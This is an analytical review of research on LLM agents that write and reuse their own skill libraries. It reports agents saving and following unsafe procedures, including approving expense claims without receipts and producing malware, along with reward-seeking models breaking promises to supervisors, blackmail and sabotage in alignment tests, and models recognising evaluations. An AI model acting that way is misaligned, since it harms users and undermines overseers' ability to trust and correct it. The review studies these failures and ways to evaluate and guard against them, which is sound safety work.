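Adding harmless tasks didn't remove the unsafe steps. When each update drew on a mixture of harmful and harmless tasks, the agents did harm in 48.0 percent of new tasks, compared with 46.0 percent when the harmful tasks had separate updates. In Jacobs and Campbell's dark-room experiment, an exaggerated estimate faded because it conflicted with what each newcomer saw. A harmless task doesn't correct a skill in this way if the agent can complete it with the unsafe step still in place. The success favours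 the method already in use, as in a competency trap.

The timing of exposure to harmful tasks affected harm during learning more than harm in the new session. Agents exposed early did harm in 40.7 percent of the harmless learning tasks, compared with 19.8 percent for those exposed late, presumably because more of the harmless tasks came after the harmful ones. In the new session, the rates were 44.7 percent with early exposure and 42.7 percent with late exposure.

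In the top row of the table, the agents had no saved skills, yet Hermes did harm in a quarter of the new tasks. Mao and colleagues had checked each harmless task by running an agent on it without skills and confirming that the agent did no harm. They concluded that any later harm must have come through the library. However, they describe only one such run per task, and a task on which an agent does harm one time in six would pass a single check five times in six.

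When agents learned only from harmless tasks, they did harm in an average of just 1.5 percent of new tasks, which makes the 16.0 percent harder to understand. Perhaps harmless practice gave them safe conventions to follow, whereas an agent with an empty library had to invent its own. Mao and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, although it affects how much of the harm can be attributed to the library. For Hermes, the rate with no skills was already more than half the final rate of 48.0 percent.

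### Harmless lessons and harmless requests

Zhao and colleagues, among others, found more harm after harmless practice, which might seem to conflict with the 1.5 percent figure. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, skills from such practice raised the rate of unsafe actions by an average of 10.3 percentage points across five models and three sets of tests.

Those experiments followed harmless practice with harmful requests, whereas Mao and colleagues followed it with harmless ones. Both results can be true, because practice at completing tasks can make a model more willing to do what a harmful user asks without leading it to add anything harmful to an innocent request. Harmful additions matter more for an agent that only trusted staff can use, while the loss of refusals may be the larger problem for one that takes requests from the public.

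An agent can mishandle a harmless request even when it has learned only from harmless requests. Examples include the needless refunds that Shao and colleagues observed and some of the failures that Das and colleagues searched for.

The studies also count harm differently. Mao and colleagues count it only when the agent completes a harmful objective. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* counts any unsafe action. It identifies 50 runs that became unsafe when the agent had skills, and in 24 of these the agent never completed the harmful objective. Mao and colleagues' figures, including the 1.5 percent, could therefore leave out unsafe actions in runs where the agent didn't complete the objective.

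Retrieval seems to matter in both kinds of failure. Agents took unsafe actions in 53.4 percent of runs when given harmless skills chosen to match a harmful request, 43.4 percent when given skills drawn at random from the same library, and 39.1 percent when given unrelated text of the same length. So the better retrieval that developers want for ordinary work can also make a library more dangerous.

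### SafeEvolve and what it costs

Mao and colleagues propose SafeEvolve, a safeguard that works with any method of skill evolution and acts both when the agent writes a skill and when it reuses one.

When the agent proposes a new or revised skill, a critic model reads the skill and its history, estimates its risk and marks any unsafe passages. A second model call deletes those passages or narrows a rule that is too general. If the edited file still loads and the critic rates it as less risky, it replaces the original. Otherwise, the original enters the library anyway, with the critic's assessment attached.

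When the agent later looks for a skill, SafeEvolve ranks the candidates by their estimated usefulness minus their estimated risk. If a task ends in harm, SafeEvolve adds one to the harm count of every skill the agent had retrieved for that task. It retires a skill when its harm count reaches two, or sooner if its estimated risk is high enough.

The editing step is not allowed to add anything, including checks or requests for approval. This prevents a model from filling every skill with warnings, but it also limits what the editor can repair. In the expense agent's shortcut, the critic would probably flag "Do not ask for an itemised receipt", and the editor could delete that line. The remaining procedure would still be to approve any claim that matches the card statement. The editor could restrict it to the sales team, where the twelve honest claims came from, but couldn't add the missing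 condition that a manager must know about the dinner.

The safeguard was tested only on OpenClaw, with AutoSkill and EvoSkill. In the table, "usefulness only" is a control that manages the library on the same schedule but without information about safety. SecureClaw and ClawKeeper are existing tools that protect OpenClaw. All figures are percentages of tasks in the new session, and columns that don't name a method show the average for AutoSkill and EvoSkill.

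| Safeguard | Retrieved an unsafe skill | Harm, AutoSkill | Harm, EvoSkill | Harm, average | Useful completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 | 14.7 | 28.0 | 21.3 | 53.3 |
| Usefulness only | 30.7 | 16.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 72.0 |
| SecureClaw | 24.7 | 9.3 | 0.0 | 4.7 | 60.0 |
| ClawKeeper | 25.3 | 14.7 | 0.0 | 7.3 | 59.3 |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7 | 6.7 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 40.7 |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3 | 8.0 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 52.0 |

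SafeEvolve reduced average harm from 21.3 to 4.0 percent, but useful completion fell from 53.3 to 40.7 percent. The reduction in harm is weaker evidence for its safety checks than it looks. With EvoSkill, every safeguard reduced harm from 28.0 percent to almost zero, including the control with no safety information. With AutoSkill, SafeEvolve reduced the number of harmful tasks from 11 to 5 out of 75, which could be due to chance. The drop in retrieval of unsafe skills is much more convincing. With AutoSkill, the agent retrieved an unsafe skill in 34 tasks without a safeguard and in 11 with SafeEvolve.

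Retiring skills seems to cause much of the loss in useful completion. Without that step, useful completion was 60.7 percent and harm was 5.3 percent, or eight harmful tasks in 150 compared with six under the full system. Retirement probably lowers useful completion because SafeEvolve attributes harm to every skill the agent had loaded, even if the user had asked for the harm. EvoSkill loads all its active skills for every task, so two harmful requests could lead SafeEvolve to retire the useful skills along with the dangerous ones.

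The variant SafeEvolve-UP does more to preserve useful skills. It tests an edited skill on a few harmless tasks before accepting it. If the edit has made the skill less useful, it quarantines the original, which can be restored later. It also lowers a risky skill's ranking before retiring it. Useful completion was 52.0 percent, close to the 53.3 percent without any safeguard, and harm was 5.3 percent.

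On these figures, a company running OpenClaw might prefer SecureClaw, which allowed one more harmful task in 150 than SafeEvolve and completed 29 more useful ones. But SecureClaw left many more unsafe skills in the library. If the company copied the library to an agent without the same protection, those skills could cause harm there.

Any rule that removes skills only after bad results leaves a harmful skill in use while the evidence builds up. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges this problem with its own removal rule and recommends adding checks that don't depend on statistics. In *TRUSS* (2026), the system runs each candidate skill and uses any violations to revise it before adding it to the library.

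A guard can also examine each action just before the agent takes it. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, such a guard reduced the rate of unsafe actions by 23.8 to 46.2 points, depending on the set of tests. Skills had added only 10.3 points on average, so the guard probably also stopped harm that the models would have done without skills. The guard can block an unsafe action without tracing its source, but it leaves the unsafe procedure in the library.

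### One willing model

All four agents in Mao and colleagues' study ran on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7. Without a skill library, they completed between 44 and 65 percent of the harmful tasks, depending on the agent, so the review step had many harmful successes to learn from. If the model had refused nearly all such requests, most of the evolution methods would have had far fewer unsafe procedures to save.

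The methods' learning signals also favoured harm in some combinations. SkillsVote learns from successes, which included completed harmful tasks. SkillOpt keeps an edit only if it raises the agent's score, and completing a harmful task raised the score. EvoSkill treated a refusal as a failure that a better skill might fix. Such signals are realistic for an agent that learns from its users' satisfaction, because a user who asks for something harmful will be satisfied when the agent provides it. They are less realistic for a company that decides which results count as good. AutoSkill doesn't depend on such a signal, but it still wrote and reused unsafe skills.

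Other models also follow harmful skill files. Li cites a benchmark in which attackers' skill files succeeded 69.4 percent of the time, averaged across several models, but those files didn't come from an agent's own experience. MiniMax-M2.7 both wrote and used every skill in Mao and colleagues' experiment, so their results can't show whether a more cautious model would have followed the same skills.

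## How much of the behaviour still comes from the model

A sceptic could read Mao and colleagues' results as findings only about MiniMax-M2.7. The same doubt applies to most agents, because the model writes the skills, decides which to open, works out how they apply to the task, and can decline to follow them. A company might then learn more about its expense agent by studying the model than by reading the skill files.

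Several studies from 2026 test the model's influence by changing the model while keeping the tasks, the learning method or the library the same. Most of them count completed tasks, which limits what their results can show about other behaviour. An agent could owe much of its competence to its library while its level of caution came from the model.

### Three models and the same hundred tasks

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave three models the same 100 tasks in the same order in each of five fields: law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics. After each task, the agent received feedback and could write or revise skills. In the control runs, it started every task with no skills and no memory of earlier tasks. The scores below are out of 100, averaged over the five fields.

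| Model | Each task from scratch | With accumulated experience |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.0 | 27.9 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 55.7 | 64.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.2 | 61.2 |

How much the model matters depends on which models one compares. Experience raised the score of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, by 7 points, while replacing it with GPT-5.3-Codex without any experience would have raised it by 35. But the two newer models started less than a point apart, so a company choosing between them would have gained far more from letting either one accumulate experience than from picking the better one.

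The models also built different skill libraries from the same tasks. GPT-4o accumulated more skills than the stronger GPT-5.3-Codex but used them less often in later tasks. Guan and colleagues think GPT-4o kept writing narrow skills for single tasks, while GPT-5.3-Codex combined related experience into one procedure. This difference fits Felin and Foss's argument that something in the individual has to select a lesson from experience. It is weaker evidence about how the models choose among skills, since GPT-4o may have used its skills less often only because they were less useful.

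A stronger model doesn't always write better skills, however. *SkillLearnBench* (2026) compared four ways of generating skills from experience and found that the best achieved only about 45 percent of the improvement from human-written skills. Switching to a stronger model didn't reliably close the gap. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), skills drawn from several models' runs gave a test accuracy of 73.1 percent, compared with 36.0 to 59.4 percent for skills drawn from one model's runs. Among the single models, the weaker ones supplied more useful experience. Perhaps they run into pitfalls that stronger models avoid, so their runs include a record of those pitfalls.

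Guan and colleagues added a condition in which GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 kept their earlier conversations and feedback but could not write skills. They tested it in three of the fields. On tasks where every condition produced a valid answer, the average score was 0.469 from scratch, 0.585 with the conversations alone, and 0.582 with the conversations and a skill library. The library therefore added nothing on average, though it helped when an answer had to match exactly and tended to lower scores on open-ended tasks.

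So these agents improved because they kept text from earlier tasks, and it made little difference whether anyone had turned that text into skills. The weights alone can't explain the improvement, since they were identical in all three conditions. An evaluator who deleted the skill library but left the old conversations in place might see no change and wrongly conclude that the behaviour came from the model.

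### One library in several models

*SkillRevise* (2026) provides the clearest results from an exchange test. It used 57 tasks that an agent running on GPT-5.5 had solved. The researchers installed GPT-5.5's finished skills, unchanged, in agents running on four other models, and also tested each model with skills revised specifically for it. The table gives the number of tasks solved.

| Model | No skills | GPT-5.5's skills | Skills revised for this model |
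|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 | 33 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14 | 27 | 38 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 16 | 19 | 33 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 6 | 11 | 26 |

Opus and Kimi each solved 16 tasks without skills. With the same skill files, Opus solved 17 more and Kimi solved only 3 more, a gain that could be due to chance. This is a real example of the interaction shown by the invented models A and B.

Kimi solved 33 tasks with skills written to suit it, so lack of ability alone doesn't explain its small gain. According to *SkillRevise*, a model benefits from another model's skills to the extent that it follows their conventions for using tools and checking results. For example, a GPT-5.5 skill might call for a check in a form that GPT-5.5 handles easily but Kimi tends to skip or get wrong.

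Other skill libraries lost much less of their benefit when a different model used them. In *CoEvoSkills* (2026), skills that Claude Opus 4.6 had developed raised the pass rates of six other models by about 35 to 44 percentage points. GPT-5.2's pass rate rose from about 30 percent to 65.0 percent with Claude's skills and 69.8 percent with its own, so Claude's skills produced nearly nine-tenths of the gain that its own did. *SkillCraft* (2026) had four models write skills for eight hard tasks, then tested all 16 pairings of skill writer and skill user. Claude's skills succeeded on every task no matter which model used them.

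A skill library can even make a small model outperform the model whose runs it was built from. *SKILL-DISCO* (2026) built a library from GPT-4o's runs and gave it unchanged to six models. On a set of simulated household chores, GPT-4o reached 96.3 percent success and Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, reached 98.5 percent. This suggests that Qwen's own abilities did not set the limit on its performance. But scores near 100 percent leave little room for models to differ, so easy tasks like these can hide differences in how models read a skill.

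Some measures of transfer also overstate the library's effect. *SkillAdam* (2026) reports an average "retention ratio" of 81.3 percent for skills moved from GPT-5.5 to the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. This ratio is the small model's score divided by the large model's when both have the skills. If a skill raised the large model's score from 70 to 80 but left the small model's at 64, the ratio would still be 80 percent. Comparing an agent's scores with and without the transferred skills avoids this problem. By that measure, no transfer between models, agent programs or benchmarks in *SkillOpt* (2026) lowered an agent's score.

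The transfer studies show that skill files carry a good deal of competence from one model to another, though the receiving model affects how much. This counts against the strongest claim about where behaviour comes from, that any capable model with the same library will behave the same way.

### Declining to follow

An agent that fails a task despite having a good skill may have misunderstood the skill, so success rates are weak evidence of whether a model would refuse a bad one. Shao and colleagues tested this more directly by giving every model the same hand-written memories. GPT-5 acted unsafely far less often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 recognised that the low ratings for emergency visits were misleading.

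This is the sceptic's best evidence, because it concerns harm and holds the saved text fixed. It also shows that a model's filtering can be unreliable. GPT-5 had handled every case safely without the memories, yet even it acted unsafely in about a third of the cases with them. SEABench's failure rates also differed between models, but they are weaker evidence because each model had written its own files. A high rate could mean that a model writes worse rules or that it follows them more readily.

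A good test would give several models a skill library that one of them had written from ordinary work, then count how often each model followed an unsafe procedure in it. Studies of task performance already have a suitable design. *SkillCraft*, for instance, tests 16 pairings of a model that writes skills with a model that uses them, and an evaluator could measure harm rates for the same pairings instead of success rates.

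### Habits in the weights

Training can also put a procedure into the model itself. Such a procedure is the closest thing an AI agent has to a human habit, because it needs no description line to trigger it and the model may be unable to describe it. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software makes high-scoring responses more likely.

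Training of this kind can also strengthen habits that nobody chose to reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe the process with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how an average trait changes from one generation to the next. Let s be a response's score for some trait, for instance 1 if it follows a hint from the user and 0 if it doesn't, and let T be the average score. A training step multiplies the probability of each response by some factor ω. The average then changes by

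ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω · Δs]

Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the responses that training favours tend to have the trait. E is the average over responses, and Δs is any change in a given response's score. The second term is zero for a trait visible in the response itself, because an answer that follows a hint still follows it after the model changes.

Suppose half of a model's answers follow the hint, and that these are right 75 percent of the time while the other answers are right 25 percent of the time. One step of training makes every right answer 1.2 times as likely and every wrong answer 0.8 times as likely. The share of answers that follow the hint becomes

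0.5 × (0.75 × 1.2 + 0.25 × 0.8) = 0.55

Hint-following has risen by 5 points in one step, though the training rewarded only right answers.

Soubki and colleagues trained a very small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer, which was correct 10 to 90 percent of the time, depending on the training run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The researchers then tested the trained models on 512 questions with wrong suggestions. Models whose training suggestions were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one.

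Relying on suggestions worked in training, and the habit continued after they had become useless. The expense agent made a similar mistake with its twelve dinners, but the company can at least find the rule in a file.

A trained habit can also stay hidden as long as it leads to the right action. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests for one such habit, reward-seeking, in which a model does what it believes will earn reward from its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. If the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically.

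To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing tasks and a company leadership that preferred honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences. They used training instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or recognize a test. They then gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing the work.

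They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a capabilities training run that included no safety training. The earlier version broke its promise 40 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24 percent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the later version, the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the effect of the belief grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

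The growth was specific to graders. In a set of coding tests, beliefs about the preferences of users or company leaders, with no grader involved, had a fairly steady effect throughout the run, so later versions had not just become more responsive to anything they had read. The growth may not occur in every model. In December 2026, vigji tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model, as a course project and found no such effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*).

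Reward-seeking would matter for skill evolution if it carried over to the review step. A model that has learned to look for whatever earns approval might aim to get the claim through and write its skills accordingly, which would carry a habit from its weights into the skill text. This is conjecture, because Højmark and colleagues didn't test agents with saved skills.

Researchers are still working out which kinds of training produce such habits. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to support the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. If so, the broad training that makes a model useful in many offices would also make it more likely to seek reward.

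### How far good habits carry

The sceptic's position is strongest if a model's good conduct carries over to every new situation, whatever is in its skill library. Evidence from alignment training is mixed on whether it does.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which an agent could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in dilemmas very similar to those in the tests. Its misconduct rate fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning for declining, the rate fell to about 3 percent. A larger set of such examples brought it to about 1 percent.

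A small set of a different kind worked just as well, using 3 million tokens (word fragments) compared with 85 million for the larger set of direct examples. In the smaller set, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice, so the model never had to resist temptation itself. The resulting model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. Ryle's distinction fits the two kinds of training quite well. Copying refusals gave Claude something like the smoker's single-track habit, while practice in explaining what is wrong with an action seems to have produced a tendency that could show in many ways.

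In the same study, Kutasov and colleagues report that nearly all of Anthropic's harmlessness training for the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations without tools. They think this is largely why those models misbehaved as agents. Adding tool definitions and more varied system prompts to the training improved behaviour in the agent tests, even though the model never needed the tools. So a restraint learned in one setting may not extend to another that looks different. A session in which the model has just read a confident procedure may be another such setting. That would help explain why Shao and colleagues' coding agent refused far fewer malware requests when it had its saved strategies, though nobody has shown that this is the cause.

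Developers disagree about how durable the effects of broader training are. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, had benefits that lasted through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results with another model and other documents. Those documents affected behaviour in situations close to the ones they described, but the effects tended to vanish after the model was trained to reason and didn't extend to more realistic tests. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* in December 2026 that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

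Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning could end up with different values if they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they should behave. Models evidently interpret their training in light of the values and beliefs they already have, much as they interpret skill files.

This weakens the sceptic's practical advice. Trained dispositions vary from one setting to another, so how the model behaves with an empty library is a poor guide to how it behaves with a full one, even if the weights are responsible for both. A company therefore can't test the model once, without a library, and rely on the result.

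### Two meanings of "skill"

A defender of the thesis could answer the sceptic by counting the habits in a model's weights as skills. The claim that skills govern an agent's behaviour would then be very plausible, because a model learns in training nearly everything it can do. But the claim would also lose most of its interest, because evaluators would find out how these skills affect behaviour by testing the model, as they did before agents had skill libraries.

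If "skill" means only a procedure saved outside the model, the thesis has a new implication for evaluators, who should examine files that didn't exist when the developer tested the model. But on that definition, the model may misread, ignore or refuse to follow any skill, so it seems to have final control over what the agent does.

The model can decide whether to follow a skill without being the source of the resulting behaviour. Suppose two companies rent the same model, and one company's agent demands receipts while the other's doesn't. The model can't explain the difference, since both agents use it. If their instructions and remembered facts also match, the explanation must lie in their skill libraries. The model's filtering matters less when it rejects few procedures. If it follows 90 percent of the procedures it opens, the agent will approve a claim nine times in ten with a skill that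 takes a shortcut, and send the same claim to finance just as often with a cautious one.

The sceptic can reasonably reply that the 90 percent figure describes the model, and that it may be the most important fact here. A model that follows whatever it finds in its library is a risk even if the library is harmless today, because a later review step could add something worse. On this view, what matters most is the model's tendency to write unsafe procedures and follow saved ones, which training puts in the weights.

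This seems right as an account of what could go wrong. But to predict what its agent will do, the company also has to know which procedures the agent has been given, not just that it is ready to follow them. Similarly, someone who knows that a new clerk always follows the manual still has to read the manual to predict how the clerk will treat a missing receipt.

The other half of the dilemma, that counting trained habits as skills points back to the developer's model, also holds only if the training took place before the agent started work. If a company retrained its agent's weights every night on the day's claims, the weights would come to hold habits that the agent had acquired from its own experience and the developer had never seen. Feng and colleagues' jointly trained models are already partly like this, because their success depended on weights and skill files that had adapted to each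 other. The thesis needs to distinguish dispositions that an agent brought to the job from those it picked up there. Whether a disposition is stored in a file or in the weights is only a rough guide to that, though the two distinctions coincide for most agents in 2026, because their weights don't change at work.

When a company changes models, the new model can also inherit skills that the old one wrote. In an invented case, model A writes an unsafe skill for 60 percent of sensitive jobs and follows 80 percent of the unsafe skills it opens. Model B is more careful, writing an unsafe skill for 10 percent of sensitive jobs and following 50 percent of those it opens. Suppose the agent always opens the skill for the job, and a model's readiness to follow a skill doesn't depend on who wrote it. Then the share of sensitive jobs in which the agent follows an unsafe procedure is the old model's rate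 of writing unsafe skills multiplied by the new model's rate of following them.

| | Model A uses the library | Model B uses the library |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A wrote the library** | 48% | 30% |
| **Model B wrote the library** | 8% | 5% |

If a company replaces A with B and keeps its old files, the rate falls from 48 to 30 percent. Testing B with its own library would suggest a rate of 5 percent. The extra 25 points come from A, which the company no longer uses, and will last until B or a person rewrites the files.

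## What alignment evaluations should examine

The developer of model B could have tested the model thoroughly before release and still not predicted that 30 percent, because most of the 30 percent came from one customer's files. Alignment evaluations, which test whether an AI system acts as the people responsible for it intend, usually happen before any customer's agent has saved anything.

Testing a fresh model with an empty library is still worthwhile. It can show how often the model refuses dangerous requests, whether it lies under pressure, and how it treats a bad skill file that the evaluator supplies. Any fault found this way could affect every customer. But it can't show what an agent's library will contain after six months, or how the model will behave once it has read those files. Shao and colleagues' coding agent, for example, refused almost every malware request without its saved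 strategies but only about half with them. An evaluator who tested it only without them would have overestimated how often the agent in use refused such requests.

A bad result doesn't carry over automatically either, since a cautious library can make an agent stricter than its model.

### The same model in two clinics

Suppose two clinics use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes on the model's first answer. The other wraps the model in a script that makes it ask about the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, use this example to argue that tests of a model can't support claims about the systems people build around it. They write

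B = f(M, S, C)

where B is behaviour in use, M is the model's weights, and C is the context, such as the users, the tasks and the oversight. S is the scaffolding, meaning the prompt, memory, retrieval, interface and tools around the model, so it includes a skill library. The clinics have the same M and different B, and no test of M alone can tell them apart.

This argument is sound, but it would hold even if scaffolding made only a trivial difference. Vishwarupe and colleagues ran two studies that bear on how much S matters.

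In one study, trained coders rated 16 benchmarks on eight features of how a system works with its users. No benchmark scored whether an answer helps the user check it, and only one earned even partial credit for measuring the user's control over how the model reaches an answer. Realistic source material didn't guarantee a realistic test. WildBench draws on more than a million real conversations but scores single responses. An evaluator who gave a fresh model real expense claims would have a similar problem, because the agent's history would be missing.

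The other study produced 180 transcripts from three models under four scaffolds: a plain chatbot, one that asks clarifying questions, one that confirms a plan first, and one that helps the user verify the answer. Coders who didn't know which scaffold had been used scored how well each transcript supported checking, from 0 to 2. With the verification scaffold, Claude Opus 4.7's score rose from 0.42 to the maximum of 2.00. GPT-4o scored 0.33 under every scaffold. Llama 4 Scout's scores varied little across scaffolds and were highest as a plain chatbot.

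A test with any one scaffold would therefore have predicted GPT-4o's results with the other three. The warning in the paper's title applied to Claude but, on this measure, not to GPT-4o, and evaluators could have discovered this difference only by varying the scaffold. The study is limited as evidence about skills because its scaffolds were prompts that people wrote for the study, and it measured help with checking an answer, not harm.

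### Learning after the tests

Unlike a scaffold that people write, a skill library changes as the agent works. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argued that new beliefs can change how an agent acts on values that haven't changed. A child who learns that meat comes from killing animals may become a vegetarian. If an agent concluded that "people" includes some AI systems, it would apply its commitment to being honest and helpful to people very differently. The expense agent may have undergone a smaller change of this kind. It could still be trying to do what the company wants, having learned that the company doesn't really want receipts.

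Herd thought it would be hard to block such lessons without also blocking useful ones, and pointed out that researchers could already test the effect with existing simple memory systems. The experiments on bug fixes, household chores and errands have since done roughly that. They didn't test Herd's more dramatic possibility, that an agent might reflect on its goals until it settled on a new, stable set. Herd told a reader that aligning the language model remains important because it is still the central part of a learning agent, and didn't conclude that testing the model was pointless.

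The timing of the tests also matters, because agents now keep learning after the developer's safety training and tests, which used to come last. A developer chooses a model's training exercises, can remove one that turns out to reward cheating, and tests the model afterwards. An agent at work learns from the customer's tasks, which nobody has chosen with alignment in mind. Those tasks can also reward cheating, much as billing by the hour can make people less honest about their hours.

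An evaluator could fill a library with invented skills before release. Making it as large as a real library would be easy, but giving it a realistic history would be much harder, because each file depends partly on the effects of earlier ones. For example, the expense agent's shortcut led to fast payments, which perhaps led the sales team to stop attaching receipts. The next review step then had a record in which nobody ever attached one. Copying the libraries of agents already in use avoids this difficulty, but someone then has to repeat the tests as the libraries grow.

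The problem is less serious for saved text than it would be for weights that changed as the agent worked, because evaluators can read the files and compare them with earlier versions.

### What developers test now

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights, describes an alignment assessment with tens of thousands of test transcripts, of which experts read hundreds. The testing used various scaffolds and system prompts, but it centred on the model rather than on products such as Claude Code. Anthropic acknowledges that its automated audit has relatively little coverage of very long tasks and of several agents working together.

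None of the card's section headings mentions saved skills or persistent memory. Neither do the headings in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a long review of the next model's card. Headings are weak evidence, because a test scenario could include a memory file without a heading that mentions it. But if developers routinely tested each model with and without a library of saved skills, the comparison would probably appear somewhere prominent.

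Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests in Claude Code and in computer use, which are closer to the conditions of a working agent. The tests left out the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in its products. This makes the model's own contribution easier to see, but makes the tests less like what customers use.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour separately from misalignment that depends on context. It lists among its limitations that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. Misconduct that appears only with a certain skill library would be context-dependent.

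OpenAI has a method that could be adapted to agents with saved skills. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes taking users' conversations with an older model, cutting them off at a certain point, and having a new model write the next response. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that predictions of how often a fault would occur after release were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst by a factor of about 10.

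OpenAI also replayed 120,000 of its employees' sessions with coding agents on a new model, using a second model to simulate the files and tools that the agent would have accessed. If the original agent had loaded a skill earlier in a session, the new model would read it too, so the test would resemble giving a new model an old skill library. But the replay changes the model and keeps the context, so it can't show what the context contributed. It also can't include the skills that the new model will write once customers start using it.

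Models increasingly recognize tests, and replayed sessions have the further advantage of being harder to recognize. GPT-5.2 labelled nearly all material from conventional benchmarks as a test, but only 5.1 percent of simulated traffic, about the same as for real traffic (5.4 percent). Recognizing a test can affect what a model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own analysis linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2. It objects that Anthropic gives little idea of whether this awareness made the choices better or worse. An agent that supposedly has months of experience but an empty library might make a test easy to recognize, though this is a guess.

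### Few models and countless libraries

A developer could reasonably argue that testing models without skill libraries is the only practical option. There are a few dozen important models, and any improvement to one of them reaches all its users. There may be millions of skill libraries, most of them private, and a result for one library may be out of date within a week. Testing models on their own also lets people compare developers.

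Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that evaluators have put comparability ahead of validity. They propose testing every model with the same fixed scaffolds and reporting which systems the results apply to. Fixed scaffolds would restore comparability, but they wouldn't reduce the number of libraries.

That number is a real obstacle. If a failure occurs in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent runs is

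1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An evaluator needs 299 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 1 percent of runs. Testing 1,000 libraries this thoroughly would take 299,000 runs, several times as many as the tens of thousands of transcripts in Anthropic's assessment. Even then, if all 1,000 libraries had the fault, the evaluator would probably miss it in about 50 of them.

But evaluators can learn about agents in general without testing every library. If they draw 299 libraries at random and run one randomly chosen task with each, they again have a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure whose average rate across all libraries is 1 percent. This holds whether every library fails once in a hundred runs or one library in a hundred fails every time. If they see a failure, they should be able to distinguish these cases by repeating the task a few times with the same library. If they used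 all 299 runs on one library and the fault was confined to one library in a hundred, they would have a 99 percent chance of picking a library without it.

Large effects also take far fewer runs to detect. A failure that occurs in 20 percent of runs has a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once in 14 runs, so an evaluator could check 1,000 libraries for it in 14,000 runs. Shao and colleagues' coding agent produced successful malware at about that rate after practising on bugs. Libraries also overlap, so an evaluator could test a popular skill once for many owners. Gao and colleagues found that most of the registry skills they traced into software projects were almost word-for-word copies.

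Evaluators need access to skill libraries to sample them at random. OpenAI uses only conversations from users who allow their data to improve its models, and a similar arrangement could work for skill files, although the users who agree may not be typical. So the objection rules out certifying every library, but not testing a sample of them.

### Four targets

An evaluator can test the model, a particular agent, the process that writes its skills, or what the agent does in use.

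| Target | Can detect | Misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh model | Trained tendencies that all customers inherit, including readiness to follow a supplied skill | Effects of skills that don't exist yet | Many thousands of runs, once per model |
| Snapshot of model and library | What this agent does now, and which files it depends on | Other agents, and changes after the snapshot | Hundreds or thousands of runs, again and again |
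| Process that writes skills | Unsafe procedures and missing conditions before anyone relies on them | Whether the agent will open and follow the files | A model call per work record, and someone to judge the files |
| Actions in use | Actual harm, including kinds that nobody thought to test | Harm that leaves no trace in the log | Constant monitoring, and perhaps some harm before anyone reacts |

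Testing the process that writes skills is probably the most neglected of these options relative to the effort it takes. The company could give the expense agent's review step 20 invented records of honest dinner claims, each of which a manager knew about, and count how many of the resulting skills mention the manager. It could then make the manager's knowledge more or less obvious in the records, or add one fraudulent claim to see whether the review step narrows the rule. A developer that supplies the review step could run this test before release and learn something about skill libraries that don't exist yet. SafeEvolve runs a related check on each new skill as the agent writes it.

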